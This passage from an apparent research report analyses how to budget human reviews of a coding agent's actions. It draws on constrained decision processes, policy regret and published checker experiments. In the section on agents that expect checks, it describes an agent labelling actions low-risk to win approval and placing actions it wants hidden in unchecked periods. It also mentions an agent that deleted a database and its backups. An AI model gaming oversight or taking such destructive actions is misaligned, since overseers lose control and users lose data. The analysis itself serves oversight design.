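The left side adds the harm avoided now to the harm avoided later through better actions. The right side is the price of the review, as before. If reviews don't affect later actions, h₁ and h₀ are equally good and this is the earlier online rule.

For the account table, the equation gives an odd pattern:

| Reviews left | Harm avoided now | Harm avoided later | Price of the review | Decision on step 1 |
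|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 | Review |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | Pass |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | Review |

The engineer should review the table if one or three reviews are left, but not if two are left. A threshold that falls as the remaining budget rises can't produce this pattern.

When the budget is a hard limit, the state has to include how much of it is left. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives an example in which the right choice at a given point depends on the remaining budget, so no policy that ignores the budget can be optimal. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the remaining budget to the state and identifies which of the resulting states are still feasible. For example, if a company requires a review of every deletion, a state with three deletions to come and two reviews left is already infeasible.

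There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to place at most 20 reviews among 400 actions, and each could lead to a different history. A company would therefore have to replace the history with a short summary, such as how many planned steps depend on each unreviewed file, and the quality of that summary would limit the quality of the solution.

### A price on whole policies

If the budget has to hold only on average, a price can replace the remaining budget in the state. The Lagrangian version of the Bellman equation charges λ for each unit of review:

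W_λ(h) = max over x of { r(h, x) − λcx + E[W_λ(h′)] }.

The company solves this for one penalty per review, measures how many reviews the resulting policy uses on average, and adjusts the penalty until the average fits the budget. Rajput and Vogelstein trained their coding agent on a problem of this type. At each turn, the agent either asks a question or submits code, and its reward is the share of tests that the code passes. Training covers the whole conversation, so the agent learns what to ask and when.

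The best policies for the three-step example are:

| Price per review | Best policy | Average reviews | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 6.0 | No reviews | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 to 6.0 | Step 1 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 1.0 to 2.1 | Step 2, then step 3 only if step 2 was wrong | 1.37 | 6.77 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | Steps 2 and 3 | 2 | 7.4 |
| Below 0.6 | All three steps | 3 | 8.0 |

A penalty per review finds the best policy for budgets of one and two reviews. It fails when applied to the separate scores of 0.6, 3.7 and 3.7, because any penalty low enough to include step 1 also includes the other two steps. With one review, the engineer would pick one of those two and save 3.7 instead of 6.0. Raising step 1's score to 6.0 would fix this case but select the wrong pair when there are two reviews. No fixed ranking works for both budgets, because a ranking keeps its first choice when the budget grows, and the best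 pair leaves out step 1.

A linear program explains why the price works for whole policies. Let y(h, x) be the probability that a run reaches history h and the policy then makes choice x. These visit frequencies are the unknowns. The program maximizes

Σ y(h, x) r(h, x)

under four conditions:

- The average cost of reviews stays within the budget: Σ c y(h, 1) ≤ B.
- For each starting history, y(h, 0) + y(h, 1) equals the probability of starting there.
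- For each later history h′, y(h′, 0) + y(h′, 1) = Σ P(h′ | h, x) y(h, x), where P is the probability that choice x in history h leads to h′.
- No y(h, x) is negative.

The third condition accounts for the effect of each review on later actions, which scoring each action separately ignores. The program is still linear, so the duality behind the price still holds. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) gives this result for runs of fixed length.

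Under the policy that solves the program, the engineer reviews in history h with probability y(h, 1) / (y(h, 0) + y(h, 1)). *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) notes that the best policy may have to choose at random. For example, if the budget allows an average of 1.5 reviews, the engineer should always review step 2, then review step 3 every time if step 2 was wrong and about 21% of the time if it was right. This policy saves 6.9.

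### Checking a coding agent at every step or at a few

*SWE-VERIFIER* also reports how comparing alternative actions at some or all steps changed an agent's runs on 500 software-repair tasks. The checker is a language model, not a person, and picks from three alternatives in the main experiments. In the selective version, it first scores the agent's original action and requests alternatives only if the score is low.

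| Checks on the agent MiniMax-M2.7 | Steps checked | Tasks solved | Steps per run | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 46.38 | 1.00 |
| Every step, by the agent's own model | 100% | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 38.51 | 3.35 |
| Every step, by a small model | 100% | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 39.98 | 2.26 |
| Selected steps, by an untrained small model | 12.61% | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 44.05 | 1.20 |
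| Selected steps, by a trained small model | 3.43% | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 46.36 | 1.09 |

When the agent's own model checked every step, runs became 17% shorter and cost more than three times as much, but the agent solved no more tasks. Checking 3.43% of steps with the trained model raised the success rate by 1.73 percentage points and the cost by 9%. The cost figures exclude the cost of running the small model.

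The gain is small compared with the spread between runs. If the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, the standard error of the gain is about 0.95 points, so chance could explain it. The researchers also used 202 of the same tasks to choose the threshold score below which the checker steps in. The results for a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are more convincing because they did not adjust the threshold for it. Its success rate rose from 72.60% ± 0.53 to 74.27% ± 1.01, at 1.13 times the cost. Both agents did better with each of the four selective versions tested than with no checks.

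### When shorter runs pay for the checks

Better actions can shorten a run, so checks might pay for themselves. Suppose a run without checks costs X for the text the agent reads and Y for the text it writes. Let g be the share of steps checked, n the number of alternatives, and z the fraction by which checks shorten the run. Rereading stored text costs a fraction α of the normal price, and the checker's own writing costs β times as much as the agent's. The total cost is then approximately

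(1 − z) × {X[1 + αg(n − 1)] + Y[1 + g(n − 1)] + g(X + βY)},

plus the cost of deciding which steps to check.

With three alternatives, X = 4Y, α = 0.2 and β = 2, this comes to (1 − z)(1 + 1.92g) times the cost without checks, leaving aside the cost of choosing the steps. The checks break even when

z = 1.92g / (1 + 1.92g).

| Share of steps checked | Shortening needed | Shortening needed if the checker is free |
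|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 3% |
| 15% | 22% | 10% |
| 100% | 66% | 42% |

The largest reductions in run length in the experiments were 17% for MiniMax and 19% for DeepSeek, far too small to offset the cost of checking every step. The formula may even underestimate that cost. For a 17% shorter run with every step checked, it gives 2.4 times the baseline cost, while the measured cost was 3.35 times.

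Shorter runs would help the billing engineer only slightly. If reviews cut the day's actions from 400 to 332, the same 20 reviews would cover 6% of them instead of 5%.

### Which steps to check

A preliminary experiment in *SWE-VERIFIER* compared checking in different phases of the work with checking at every fifth step. The experiment used five alternatives, and the agent's own model was the checker.

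| Steps checked | Share of all steps | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Writing the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Finishing and submitting | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |

Without checks, the agent solved 75.5% of tasks. Checking only the last phase gave the best result with the fewest checks, while checking every fifth step did slightly worse than no checks. But the ranking is weak evidence because each row of the results is a single run, and the best and worst differ by only eight tasks out of 500, about the same as the spread between runs without checks. The reported costs also exclude the cost of the model that identified the phases.

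The last phase may matter because a coding agent can redo an earlier edit but can't take back a submission. On one task, the agent found a working fix in all four runs that the researchers examined, but in two of them it then dropped a necessary file during cleanup and submitted a broken patch. The billing migration has both kinds of risk, since the account table comes early and its errors spread, while deleting the old invoices comes late and is hard to undo.

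The timing of reviews matters less when all steps are alike. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models a user who confirms an agent's steps and has to go back when one is wrong. If each step has at most a 70% chance of being right, the user should check nearly every step. In simulations, the best schedule was only slightly faster than checking at random at the best rate, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right number of checks.

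The best timing also depends on how much a review repairs. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026), each review removes a share of all the error accumulated so far, whereas a review in the three-step example fixes only one step. If the engineer instead traces an error in the invoices back to the account table and corrects both, reviewing step 2 alone saves 6.4, more than the 6.0 from reviewing step 1. The best pair is still steps 2 and 3, so the greedy choice now finds it. Asking reviewers to find the source of an error can therefore help more than improving the schedule.

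### When an intervention makes the agent worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) show in *The Intervention Paradox* that intervening can also turn a successful run into a failure. They trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail, and it rated a failing case as more likely to fail than a successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's record.

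On a set of factual questions, MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly without interventions and at most 38.5% with them. Two other agents did about the same with interventions as without, or slightly worse. On a set of simulated household tasks that agents usually failed, the best version of the interventions raised one agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Let p be the probability that the agent fails without interventions, r the share of those failures that interventions turn into successes, and d the share of successes that they turn into failures. The success rate changes by

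pr − (1 − p)d,

so interventions help only if p > d/(r + d). In a trial on the household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so interventions helped. For an agent that fails 10% of the time, interventions that rescue 60% of the failures must spoil less than 6.7% of the successes. In the decision process, this damage appears as a review that makes the next history worse than a pass would.

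Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer. These interventions were very different from a careful review, so the result doesn't contradict the advice to review the account table first. The software interrupted agents that had made no mistake, and its standard warning did not explain what was wrong. An engineer who finds the table correct can approve it without adding anything to the agent's record.

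More detailed feedback is not always safer, though. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, MiniMax's success rate fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%. They did not test explanations written by people.

### Reviews that build skill

Reviews can also improve later work by teaching the reviewer and the agent. In *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, Heydari (2026) studies how to organize work between people and AI when the arrangement changes what each can do. In one model, four cases arrive in each of 30 periods, and an AI takes each case through three stages. A case succeeds only if all three results are right. Each stage has one specialist who can review the AI's work, but there is time for only one review per period.

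At the start, each AI makes an error 40% of the time, and each specialist corrects 40% of the errors they review. A review has a 25% chance of moving the specialist to the next of three skill levels. A successful correction has an 80% chance of making that stage's AI more accurate in all later cases.

The first review is worth doing only because it may improve the AI. It corrects an error with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the other two stages are both right with probability 0.36, so its immediate effect is to add 0.058 successful cases. That is less than the specialist's time, which costs the equivalent of 0.083 successful cases. But the review also has a 12.8% chance of improving the AI, which would add 0.216 successful cases in every later period, and the expected gain in the next period alone covers the loss. A policy based only on immediate value would never start reviewing, so the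 system would never improve. It would end with about 17.3 successful cases, with later cases counting slightly less than early ones.

| Review policy | Successful cases, less review costs |
|---|---|
| Random stage each period | 26.3 |
| Fixed rotation | 26.6 |
| Best schedule set in advance | 26.6 |
| Best policy that responds to progress | 29.2 |
| Simple priority rule | 29.2 |

The simple rule reviews the stage with the least accurate AI and breaks ties in favor of the more skilled specialist. It stops when every AI has reached its highest level, and it reviews in the last period only if the immediate gain covers the cost. This rule achieves 99.998% of the best policy's improvement over the best schedule set in advance.

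Most of the benefit of responding to progress depends on the AI learning. When both the AI and the specialists can improve, responding to progress adds 2.53 successful cases over the best schedule set in advance. It adds 1.04 if only the AI can improve, and almost nothing if only the specialists can.

Heydari assumes that the company can observe every skill level and that nobody forgets. A company with 20 reviews a day would find skill levels hard to measure. Its corrections would also have to reach the agent in later runs, for example through the agent's standing instructions. A one-day migration leaves little time for corrections to improve the agent's work, but a company that uses the same agent for months should give extra weight to reviews that can prevent a whole class of errors.

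### Agents that expect to be checked

An agent may also change its behavior because it expects a check. In one version of *SWE-VERIFIER*, the agent knew that a checker would choose among the alternatives it proposed. Its success rate fell from 75.5% to 70.2% with three alternatives and to 69.2% with five. Runs became shorter, and the agent departed most from its usual way of working as it moved from exploring the code to fixing it. These results come from single runs, but the loss is several times the usual spread. Knowing about the check may not have caused the whole loss, because the prompt also told the agent to produce varied alternatives, which may have distracted it.

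A different problem arises when those under review want approval and supply the information used to decide who gets checked. *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (Taori, 2026) studies an employer with k identical jobs and n applicants who arrive one at a time. Each applicant knows their own value to the employer and reports it, truthfully or not. The employer can check only m reports, fewer than k, and a check always reveals the truth. The state consists of the applicant's place in line, the jobs left and the checks left.

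If a higher report gave an applicant a better chance of being hired without a check, everyone would report a high value. That chance therefore has to be the same for every report, and the employer can use reports only to decide whom to check. Under the best policy, the employer checks applicants who report a value above a threshold and hires them if the report is true. The threshold is the future value of keeping both the job and the check, minus the future value after using one of each. It rises with the number of applicants still to come and falls when more jobs or checks are left.

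Suppose there are three applicants, two jobs and one check, and the applicants' values are uniform between 0 and 1. The employer can hire the first applicant unchecked, which earns 0.5 on average. That leaves two applicants, one job and one check, which earns 0.625, as in the earlier problem of two actions and one review, for a total of 1.125. The employer can instead check the first applicant if they report more than 0.5, which also earns 1.125 on average. Taori proves that the two options are always equally good when jobs outnumber checks, so the employer can also choose between them at random. When there are as many checks as jobs, using the threshold is strictly better.

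With 400 applicants, 380 jobs and 20 checks, one optimal plan is to hire the first 360 applicants unchecked and save every check for the last 40. This works only because applicants can't choose when they arrive. An agent that controls the order of its actions could put any actions it wants to hide among the first 360. Random checks are just as good in the model and leave no safe period.

Unlike the employer, the billing company has no fixed number of actions to approve. Its agent also proposes hundreds of actions, so the company could respond to one false report by checking later actions more closely, which the model doesn't allow. But the argument about reports still applies. If the software lets through every action the agent labels low-risk, an agent that seeks approval has a reason to label everything low-risk. The company should take its risk scores from a source the agent can't influence,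 or randomly check some of the actions labeled low-risk.

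## Bound the regret when reviews change later actions

When reviews change the agent's later actions, a definition of regret has to specify which list of actions the oracle faces. The usual definition gives the oracle the same list the policy faced, which can make a bad policy look perfect.

### How ordinary regret misleads

In the earlier three-step example, an error in the account table spreads to the invoices and the refunds. An engineer with one review should check the table, which leaves 2.0 units of expected harm. Suppose the policy checks the invoices instead and leaves 4.3 units. Ordinary regret measures what a different review would have achieved on the policy's own list, where nobody corrected the table. On that list, reviewing the table prevents only its own 0.6 units, while reviewing either the refunds or the invoices prevents 3.7. The policy's ordinary regret is therefore zero,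 even though it left 2.3 more units of harm than necessary.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to correct this. Let ℓ_t(x_1, …, x_t) be the harm at action t, which may depend on every review decision so far, and let x_t* be the oracle's decisions. The two definitions are

ordinary regret = Σ ℓ_t(x_1, …, x_t) − Σ ℓ_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, x_t*),

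policy regret = Σ ℓ_t(x_1, …, x_t) − Σ ℓ_t(x_1*, …, x_t*).

In ordinary regret, the oracle makes its own decision at action t, but the agent still reacts to the policy's earlier decisions, so nobody could carry out the oracle's plan. In policy regret, the agent reacts to the oracle's own earlier decisions. The two definitions agree when earlier decisions don't affect later harm, as in the multisecretary problem.

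An algorithm can also keep ordinary regret low by making the alternatives worse. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe one that finds an option that makes every later choice bring the maximum loss, and then keeps picking it. The algorithm loses as much as possible, but its regret stops growing because every alternative would lose just as much on the same list of losses. A review policy could do the same by interrupting the agent so clumsily that all its later actions fail, with or without a review.

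Low ordinary regret and low policy regret can even be incompatible, as Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) show in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*. In their example, a player whose last two choices were the same earns 1/2 for repeating that choice and 1 for switching. If the last two choices differ, the player earns nothing. Always making the same choice earns T/2 over T rounds, the most possible over a long run, so this player has low policy regret. But switching would have earned 1 in every round, so the player's ordinary regret is about T/2. A player who alternates between two choices has almost no ordinary regret, because no option earns anything after two different choices, but has high policy regret because alternating earns almost nothing.

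### One early choice that affects the whole run

Policy regret is the right measure, but without further assumptions no policy can keep it low. Suppose the agent's first action sets the plan for matching old customers to new accounts. The agent then deletes the old customer numbers, so nobody can change the plan later. The other 399 actions do no harm if the plan is good, but if it is bad, each does 1 unit of harm that no review can prevent.

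There are two possible worlds. In world A, the agent's plan is bad and a review would fix it. In world B, the plan is good, but the agent would misunderstand the reviewer's comments and switch to a bad plan. The engineer cannot tell the two worlds apart before action 1. The policy reviews action 1 with probability p.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Best decision on action 1 | Review | Pass |
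| Harm after the best decision | 0 | 0 |
| Policy's expected harm | 399(1 − p) | 399p |
| Policy's ordinary regret | 0 | 0 |

The policy's expected harm in the two worlds adds up to 399, so its policy regret is at least 199.5 in one of them. With 40,000 actions, this lower bound would be about 20,000. Ordinary regret is zero in both worlds, because later reviews make no difference once the plan is set.

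*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem of this kind "Heaven or Hell". Unlike in the earlier case of two date formats, the harm at action 2 shows which world it is, but too late for the engineer to use the information.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adversary that remembers the whole run. Any algorithm has some option that it picks first with positive probability p. An adversary can set every later loss to 1 if the algorithm picked that option first and to 0 otherwise. The algorithm then loses p(T − 1) on average, while always picking a different option loses nothing, so the algorithm's policy regret grows linearly with T.

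The result depends on comparing the company with an oracle that knows which world it is in. If the company knows that world A has a 90% chance, it should review action 1 and accept 39.9 units of expected harm. An oracle that knew only those odds would make the same choice, so regret against it would be zero. Testing the agent on a copy of the data can improve the company's estimate of those odds before the run starts.

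### When the agent forgets old reviews

The adversary in this proof never forgets the first choice. Arora, Dekel and Tewari also study adversaries with bounded memory, where each loss depends only on the current choice and the m choices before it. They turn an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret in four steps:

1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m.
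2. Let the algorithm pick one option and use it for the whole block.
3. Give the algorithm the average loss over the block, as if the block were one round.
4. Repeat for the next block.

If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the new one has policy regret of at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The original algorithm makes T/τ decisions, and each now affects τ rounds, which gives the term τR(T/τ). In the first m rounds of each block, the losses still depend on choices from the previous block. This adds at most m to the regret per block, or Tm/τ in total. The final τ term covers any rounds left over at the end.

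If R(J) grows like √J, blocks of about T^(1/3) rounds balance the two main terms, and policy regret grows like T^(2/3). More generally, ordinary regret of order J^q leads to policy regret of order T^(1/(2−q)).

| What the algorithm chooses | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|
| One of k options | T^(1/2) | T^(2/3) |
| A set of items, with submodular losses | T^(2/3) | T^(3/4) |
| A point in a convex set, with linear losses | T^(2/3) | T^(3/4) |
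| A point in a convex set, with convex losses | T^(3/4) | T^(4/5) |

For linear losses, a different algorithm reaches T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, if it knows m.

A billing engineer could use this method to choose between two review thresholds. Suppose the run has 8,000 actions, each doing at most 1 unit of harm, and the agent's behaviour depends on the last five review decisions. With blocks of 20 actions, the regret bound for the standard bandit algorithm EXP3 is about 1,250 + 2,000 + 20 = 3,270 units, or 41% of the maximum possible harm. With 8 million actions and blocks of 200, it is about 4%. In both cases, most of the bound comes from the first five actions of each block, which review decisions in the previous block can still affect.

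Because a threshold is a rule and not a single decision, this calculation requires the agent's behaviour to depend only on the new threshold once five actions have passed since a change. The method also doesn't enforce a review budget, so a low threshold could use up the engineer's reviews within a few blocks. And it needs the average loss over each block, which the engineer can't observe if unreviewed actions give no feedback.

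Arora, Dinitz and colleagues credit Dekel and colleagues with proving that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate for bandit problems of this kind. Better rates therefore need stronger assumptions about how the other side reacts.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) gives a policy regret bound of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the run consists of T separate episodes. Each episode is a game in which a learner and an opponent both see only part of the situation. The opponent follows a fixed rule based on the learner's last m policies. In the billing example, an episode could be one day and the opponent could be the agent, which adjusts to the review policies of the last m days. The rule can't change over time, whereas the losses in the earlier setting can change arbitrarily from round to round.

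The learner keeps each policy for a period of at most 2 episodes at first, then 4, then 8 and so on. After each policy change, it discards the data from the next m − 1 episodes, when the opponent is still reacting to the old policy. It also ends a period early if new data contradict the model it used to choose the policy. Without this check, the learner could keep a badly chosen policy for a constant share of the episodes. Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on order √T, even if the opponent ignores the learner's policies.

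The result extends to an opponent whose memory fades by a factor γ with each episode. The learner then discards about log(2T)/(1 − γ) episodes after each change of policy. With one episode a day and T = 1,000, that is about 15 days per change if γ is 0.5 and 76 days if γ is 0.9. A company whose agent keeps a long record of past corrections would therefore learn very little from each change.

Several of Arora's other assumptions fit the review problem poorly. The learner sees its reward at every step, but an engineer doesn't see the harm from an unreviewed action. The opponent's behaviour is assumed to change smoothly with the learner's policy, but a single comment can make a coding agent abandon its plan. Again, nothing limits the total number of reviews.

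### When the company can undo a mistake

Assuming that the company can recover from any state also rules out the two-world example. Suppose the engineer can always return the system to the state it would be in under the oracle within D actions, each doing at most 1 unit of harm. Once somebody notices a wrong decision, it then adds at most D more units of harm. If the company had a backup from before action 1, the engineer could see the harm at action 2 and restore the old data over the next five actions. The wrong plan would do at most 6 units of harm instead of 399.

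In a Markov decision process, the usual form of this assumption is that the process is communicating, meaning that the decision-maker can reach every state from every other state. Arora, Dekel and Tewari credit Ryabko and Hutter with a related result, that an algorithm can learn to do well in the long run if the environment allows quick recovery from mistakes.

The assumption can fail in practice. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted the backups. Restoring a backup of the billing database doesn't reverse a refund or unsend an email to a customer. Recovery starts only when somebody notices the error, which may take a long time if the engineer reviews 5% of the actions.

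Some papers avoid the problem by comparing the algorithm with an oracle that starts from the algorithm's current state at each step. Plaut and colleagues point out that this comparison counts an agent that has entered Hell as successful, because every action there is equally good. Ordinary regret has the same flaw.

Plaut and colleagues instead allow irreversible mistakes and let the agent ask a mentor for help. The mentor shows which action they would take. Regret is the mentor's expected reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. The agent never sees its rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers.

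At each step, a learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent takes it without help only if the mentor chose the same action in a sufficiently similar situation before. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. It also asks at random times so that the algorithm keeps learning. The method works only if advice from one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, and if the agent can measure similarity reliably. Plaut and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar situations is a major open problem.

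The proof splits regret into two parts. State-based regret measures how much worse the agent's situations are than the mentor's, assuming the mentor's action in each. Action-based regret measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the situations the agent reaches. One irreversible mistake can spoil up to T later steps, so the expected amount of irreversible damage has to go to zero as T grows. The proof shows that it does, and that both total regret and the expected number of questions grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation.

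This growth is sublinear but very fast. Ignoring constants, 400 actions would require about 89 questions with one dimension and 305 with ten. The agent would need help with only 5% of its actions if a run contained 160,000 actions with one dimension, or 64 million with two. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent data before the run could reduce these numbers considerably. The number of questions also depends on how often the agent meets something unfamiliar, so the method can't guarantee that 20 reviews will be enough.

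### Budgets over repeated episodes

Resetting to the same conditions also prevents one mistake from affecting the rest of the run. Suppose a company migrates a different branch's billing data each day, starting each migration from a clean copy of the software. A bad account table then affects only that day's migration, and the company can use what it learns in the next one.

*Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) studies K episodes that share one hard budget. The learner doesn't know the rewards, how much of the budget each choice uses, or how its choices affect later states. Before each episode, it makes optimistic estimates from its data, assuming high rewards and low budget use for choices it has rarely tried. It then solves for visit frequencies with a linear program like the earlier one.

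To avoid overspending, the learner plans to use only (1 − ε)B/K per episode on average. Let A_K be a bound on the total regret and total overspending that the same method would have over K episodes if the budget had to hold only on average. This bound grows like √K. Brantley and colleagues set ε = A_K/B, so the reserve covers the possible overspending. If B is larger than A_K, then with high probability the learner stays within the budget and loses at most

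2H·A_K/B

per episode, where H is the number of steps in an episode. If the budget grows in proportion to K, the loss per episode falls like 1/√K. If the budget grows only like √K, the bound on the loss per episode stays constant, so the budget has to grow faster than that.

Their oracle is the best policy that meets the budget on average. They show that this policy earns at least as much as the best policy that adapts to its history and never exceeds the budget, so the regret bound also holds against that second policy.

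In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, the budget refills at the start of each episode. This is closer to the billing engineer's situation. The policy takes the remaining budget into account, and its regret over T steps in total is of order

√(dHSAT),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of budgets, S the number of states without the budget, and A the number of choices at each step.

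Adding the remaining budget to the state could make learning much slower, because the learner would have to relearn every state at each budget level. The algorithm avoids this by relying on each choice using the same amount of budget however much remains. It learns that amount once for each state and choice, then subtracts it from the budget. The size of the budget therefore affects regret only through a logarithm. Computing the policy still takes much longer with large budgets, and the time grows exponentially with the number of budgets.

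Suppose we can describe the billing agent with 10 states and two choices, review or pass. With one budget and 400 actions a day, the formula gives a regret of about 1,800√K over K days. Average regret falls below 20 units a day, or one unit per review, only after about 8,000 days. Under the bound of Brantley and colleagues, this would take about 8 quadrillion days, mainly because A_K grows like H^2.5. Both estimates ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

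These are worst-case bounds, and learning can be much faster in practice. Brantley and colleagues' method needed far fewer episodes than earlier methods in tests on two small grid worlds with 30 steps per episode. A company could also shorten the episodes by treating each stage of the migration as one step. With 20 stages a day and the same 10 states and two choices, √(dHSAT) falls to about 89√K, and the average falls below 20 units after 20 days. But the engineer would then decide once per stage how many actions to review, which would require more than two choices.

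Both methods also observe the reward at each step, so they don't solve the problem of selective feedback. For a single migration, K is 1 and their bounds aren't useful. Brantley and colleagues credit Cheung with a bound for a single long run. That bound requires a budget of order T^(2/3) or more and a strong reachability assumption, roughly that the learner can always get from one state to another, which excludes irreversible mistakes.

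### When each review has little influence

Even when the engineer can't undo mistakes or start again, policy regret can be low if each review has only a small effect on later actions. The bounds below come from a short calculation, not a published theorem.

Let x stand for the policy's full sequence of decisions and x* for the oracle's. Let u_t(x) be the harm at action t if nobody reviews it, and v_t(x) the value of reviewing it. Both may depend on earlier decisions. Suppose every review uses one unit of the budget and the number of actions is fixed. The policy's total harm is then

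Σ u_t(x) − Σ v_t(x) x_t.

Now suppose that, whatever the other decisions are, adding or removing one review changes the later values of u and v by at most L in total. This total adds the sizes of the changes, so increases and decreases don't cancel.

Subtracting the oracle's total harm from the policy's gives

policy regret = Σ v_t(x)(x_t* − x_t) + Σ [u_t(x) − u_t(x*)] + Σ [v_t(x*) − v_t(x)] x_t*.

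The sum with x_t* − x_t compares the two sets of reviews on the policy's own list, so it is at most R, the policy's regret on that list. To bound the other two sums, start with the policy's reviews and remove them one at a time, then add the oracle's one at a time. This takes at most 2B changes, and each changes the sums by at most L. Therefore

policy regret ≤ R + 2BL.

In the three-step example, if the policy reviews the invoices and the oracle reviews the table, the three sums are 0.6 − 3.7 = −3.1, 5.4 and 0, which add up to the policy regret of 2.3. But the bound is very loose here. Reviewing the table changes the later harm by 5.4 and the later review values by another 5.4, so L is 10.8. With R = 0 and B = 1, the bound is 21.6, more than all the harm in the example.

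The bound is more useful when reviews mostly affect separate records. Correcting one customer's address, for example, may change only that customer's next invoice. If L is 0.05 units and the engineer has 20 reviews, the effect of reviews on later actions adds at most 2 units of regret.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove a similar bound for two players in a repeated game. Each player's policy regret is at most their ordinary regret plus a term for how much the other player's choices shift when the last m moves change. For two standard algorithms, this shift adds up to about m√T over the whole game, so policy regret also grows like √T if m is fixed. Regret would be easier to bound for the same reason if an agent adapted gradually to reviews.

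### What R has to cover

The regret bound R must hold for the list of actions that results from the policy's own reviews. The √T bound for dual descent assumes that review values are independent draws from one distribution. This assumption fails if earlier reviews affect later values. Bounds that assume an adversary chooses every action allow this dependence, but they guarantee only a fraction of the oracle's value.

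A small L solves this problem too. Suppose the review values would be independent draws in a run without reviews. The policy makes at most B reviews, so it changes these values by at most BL in total. The changes can raise the oracle's value on the policy's list by at most BL and lower the policy's by at most BL. Adding 2BL to the earlier bound for dual descent therefore gives a valid R, and

policy regret ≤ ½ v_max √(Tρ(1 − ρ)) + 4BL,

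where v_max is the largest possible review value in a run without reviews and ρ = B/T. For 400 actions, 20 reviews and v_max = 1, this is 2.2 + 80L. If L is 0.01, the bound is 3 units. If L is 0.25, it is about 22, which is more than 20 reviews would be worth without any influence on later actions.

### Longer runs and changing costs

The bound gets worse in long runs if the budget grows with the number of actions. When the engineer reviews 5% of the actions, 2BL equals 0.1TL. To keep this term at order √T, L has to shrink in proportion to 1/√T. If L is 0.05 for a run of 400 actions, it would have to be 0.005 for a run of 40,000.

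In a migration, L may grow instead, because more steps use the same account table. The company can limit this by dividing the customers into batches and building a separate table for each. A review then affects only one batch, so L stays constant as the run gets longer. The bound still grows in proportion to T, but with L = 0.05, reviews' influence on later actions adds at most 0.005 units per action.

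Reviews can also change how long later reviews take. Suppose the budget is in minutes, no run has room for more than N reviews, and one review changes the total length of later reviews by at most M minutes. The oracle's plan may then take up to 2NM minutes more on the policy's list than on its own. By the earlier duality argument, an extra minute is worth at most λ, the price on the policy's list. If R measures the shortfall from the relaxed optimum on that list, then

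policy regret ≤ R + 2NL + 2NMλ.

With 20 reviews, M = 1 and a price of $15 a minute, changing review times add at most $600.

When a review makes the agent add or drop actions, we can count an action that occurs in only one of the two runs as having no harm and no review value in the other. L must then include the full harm and review value of every action a review adds or removes. If one comment leads the agent to add a dozen risky steps, L will probably be too large for the bound to help.

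### A template for a full theorem

To state a full theorem, we would first have to specify what the oracle knows. A reasonable choice is an oracle that knows how the agent reacts to reviews and how likely each kind of error is, but not which errors will occur. It should start from the same state as the policy, with the same budget and reviewer, and its own reviews should determine the actions it faces.

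The theorem could then bound policy regret by a sum of five terms:

policy regret ≤ learning values + learning the price + running out early + trajectory coupling + reviewer error.

| Term | Published bounds | Single long run in which reviews change later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Learning values | K log T/γ or √(KT) for KL-PBD; √(dHSAT) for episodes with a daily budget, including the cost of learning how the agent reacts | KL-PBD's proof does not apply, because it needs questions that arrive independently of earlier decisions |
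| Learning the price | √T for dual descent with independent values | The calculation above, if L is small |
| Running out early | Dual descent limits early overspending on every list; Brantley and colleagues keep a reserve | The limit for dual descent still holds |
| Trajectory coupling | T^(2/3) with bounded memory; √T over episodes | Cheung's bound if the learner can recover; Plaut and colleagues' bound with a mentor and no fixed budget; 2BL from the calculation above |
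| Reviewer error | None in these papers | None in these papers |

The regret from running out of budget early is the easiest term to carry over. Balseiro and colleagues prove their bound on overspending for every possible list of actions, so it holds even if earlier reviews affected the list. The bound assumes that the number of actions is known in advance and that no single review uses too much of the budget.

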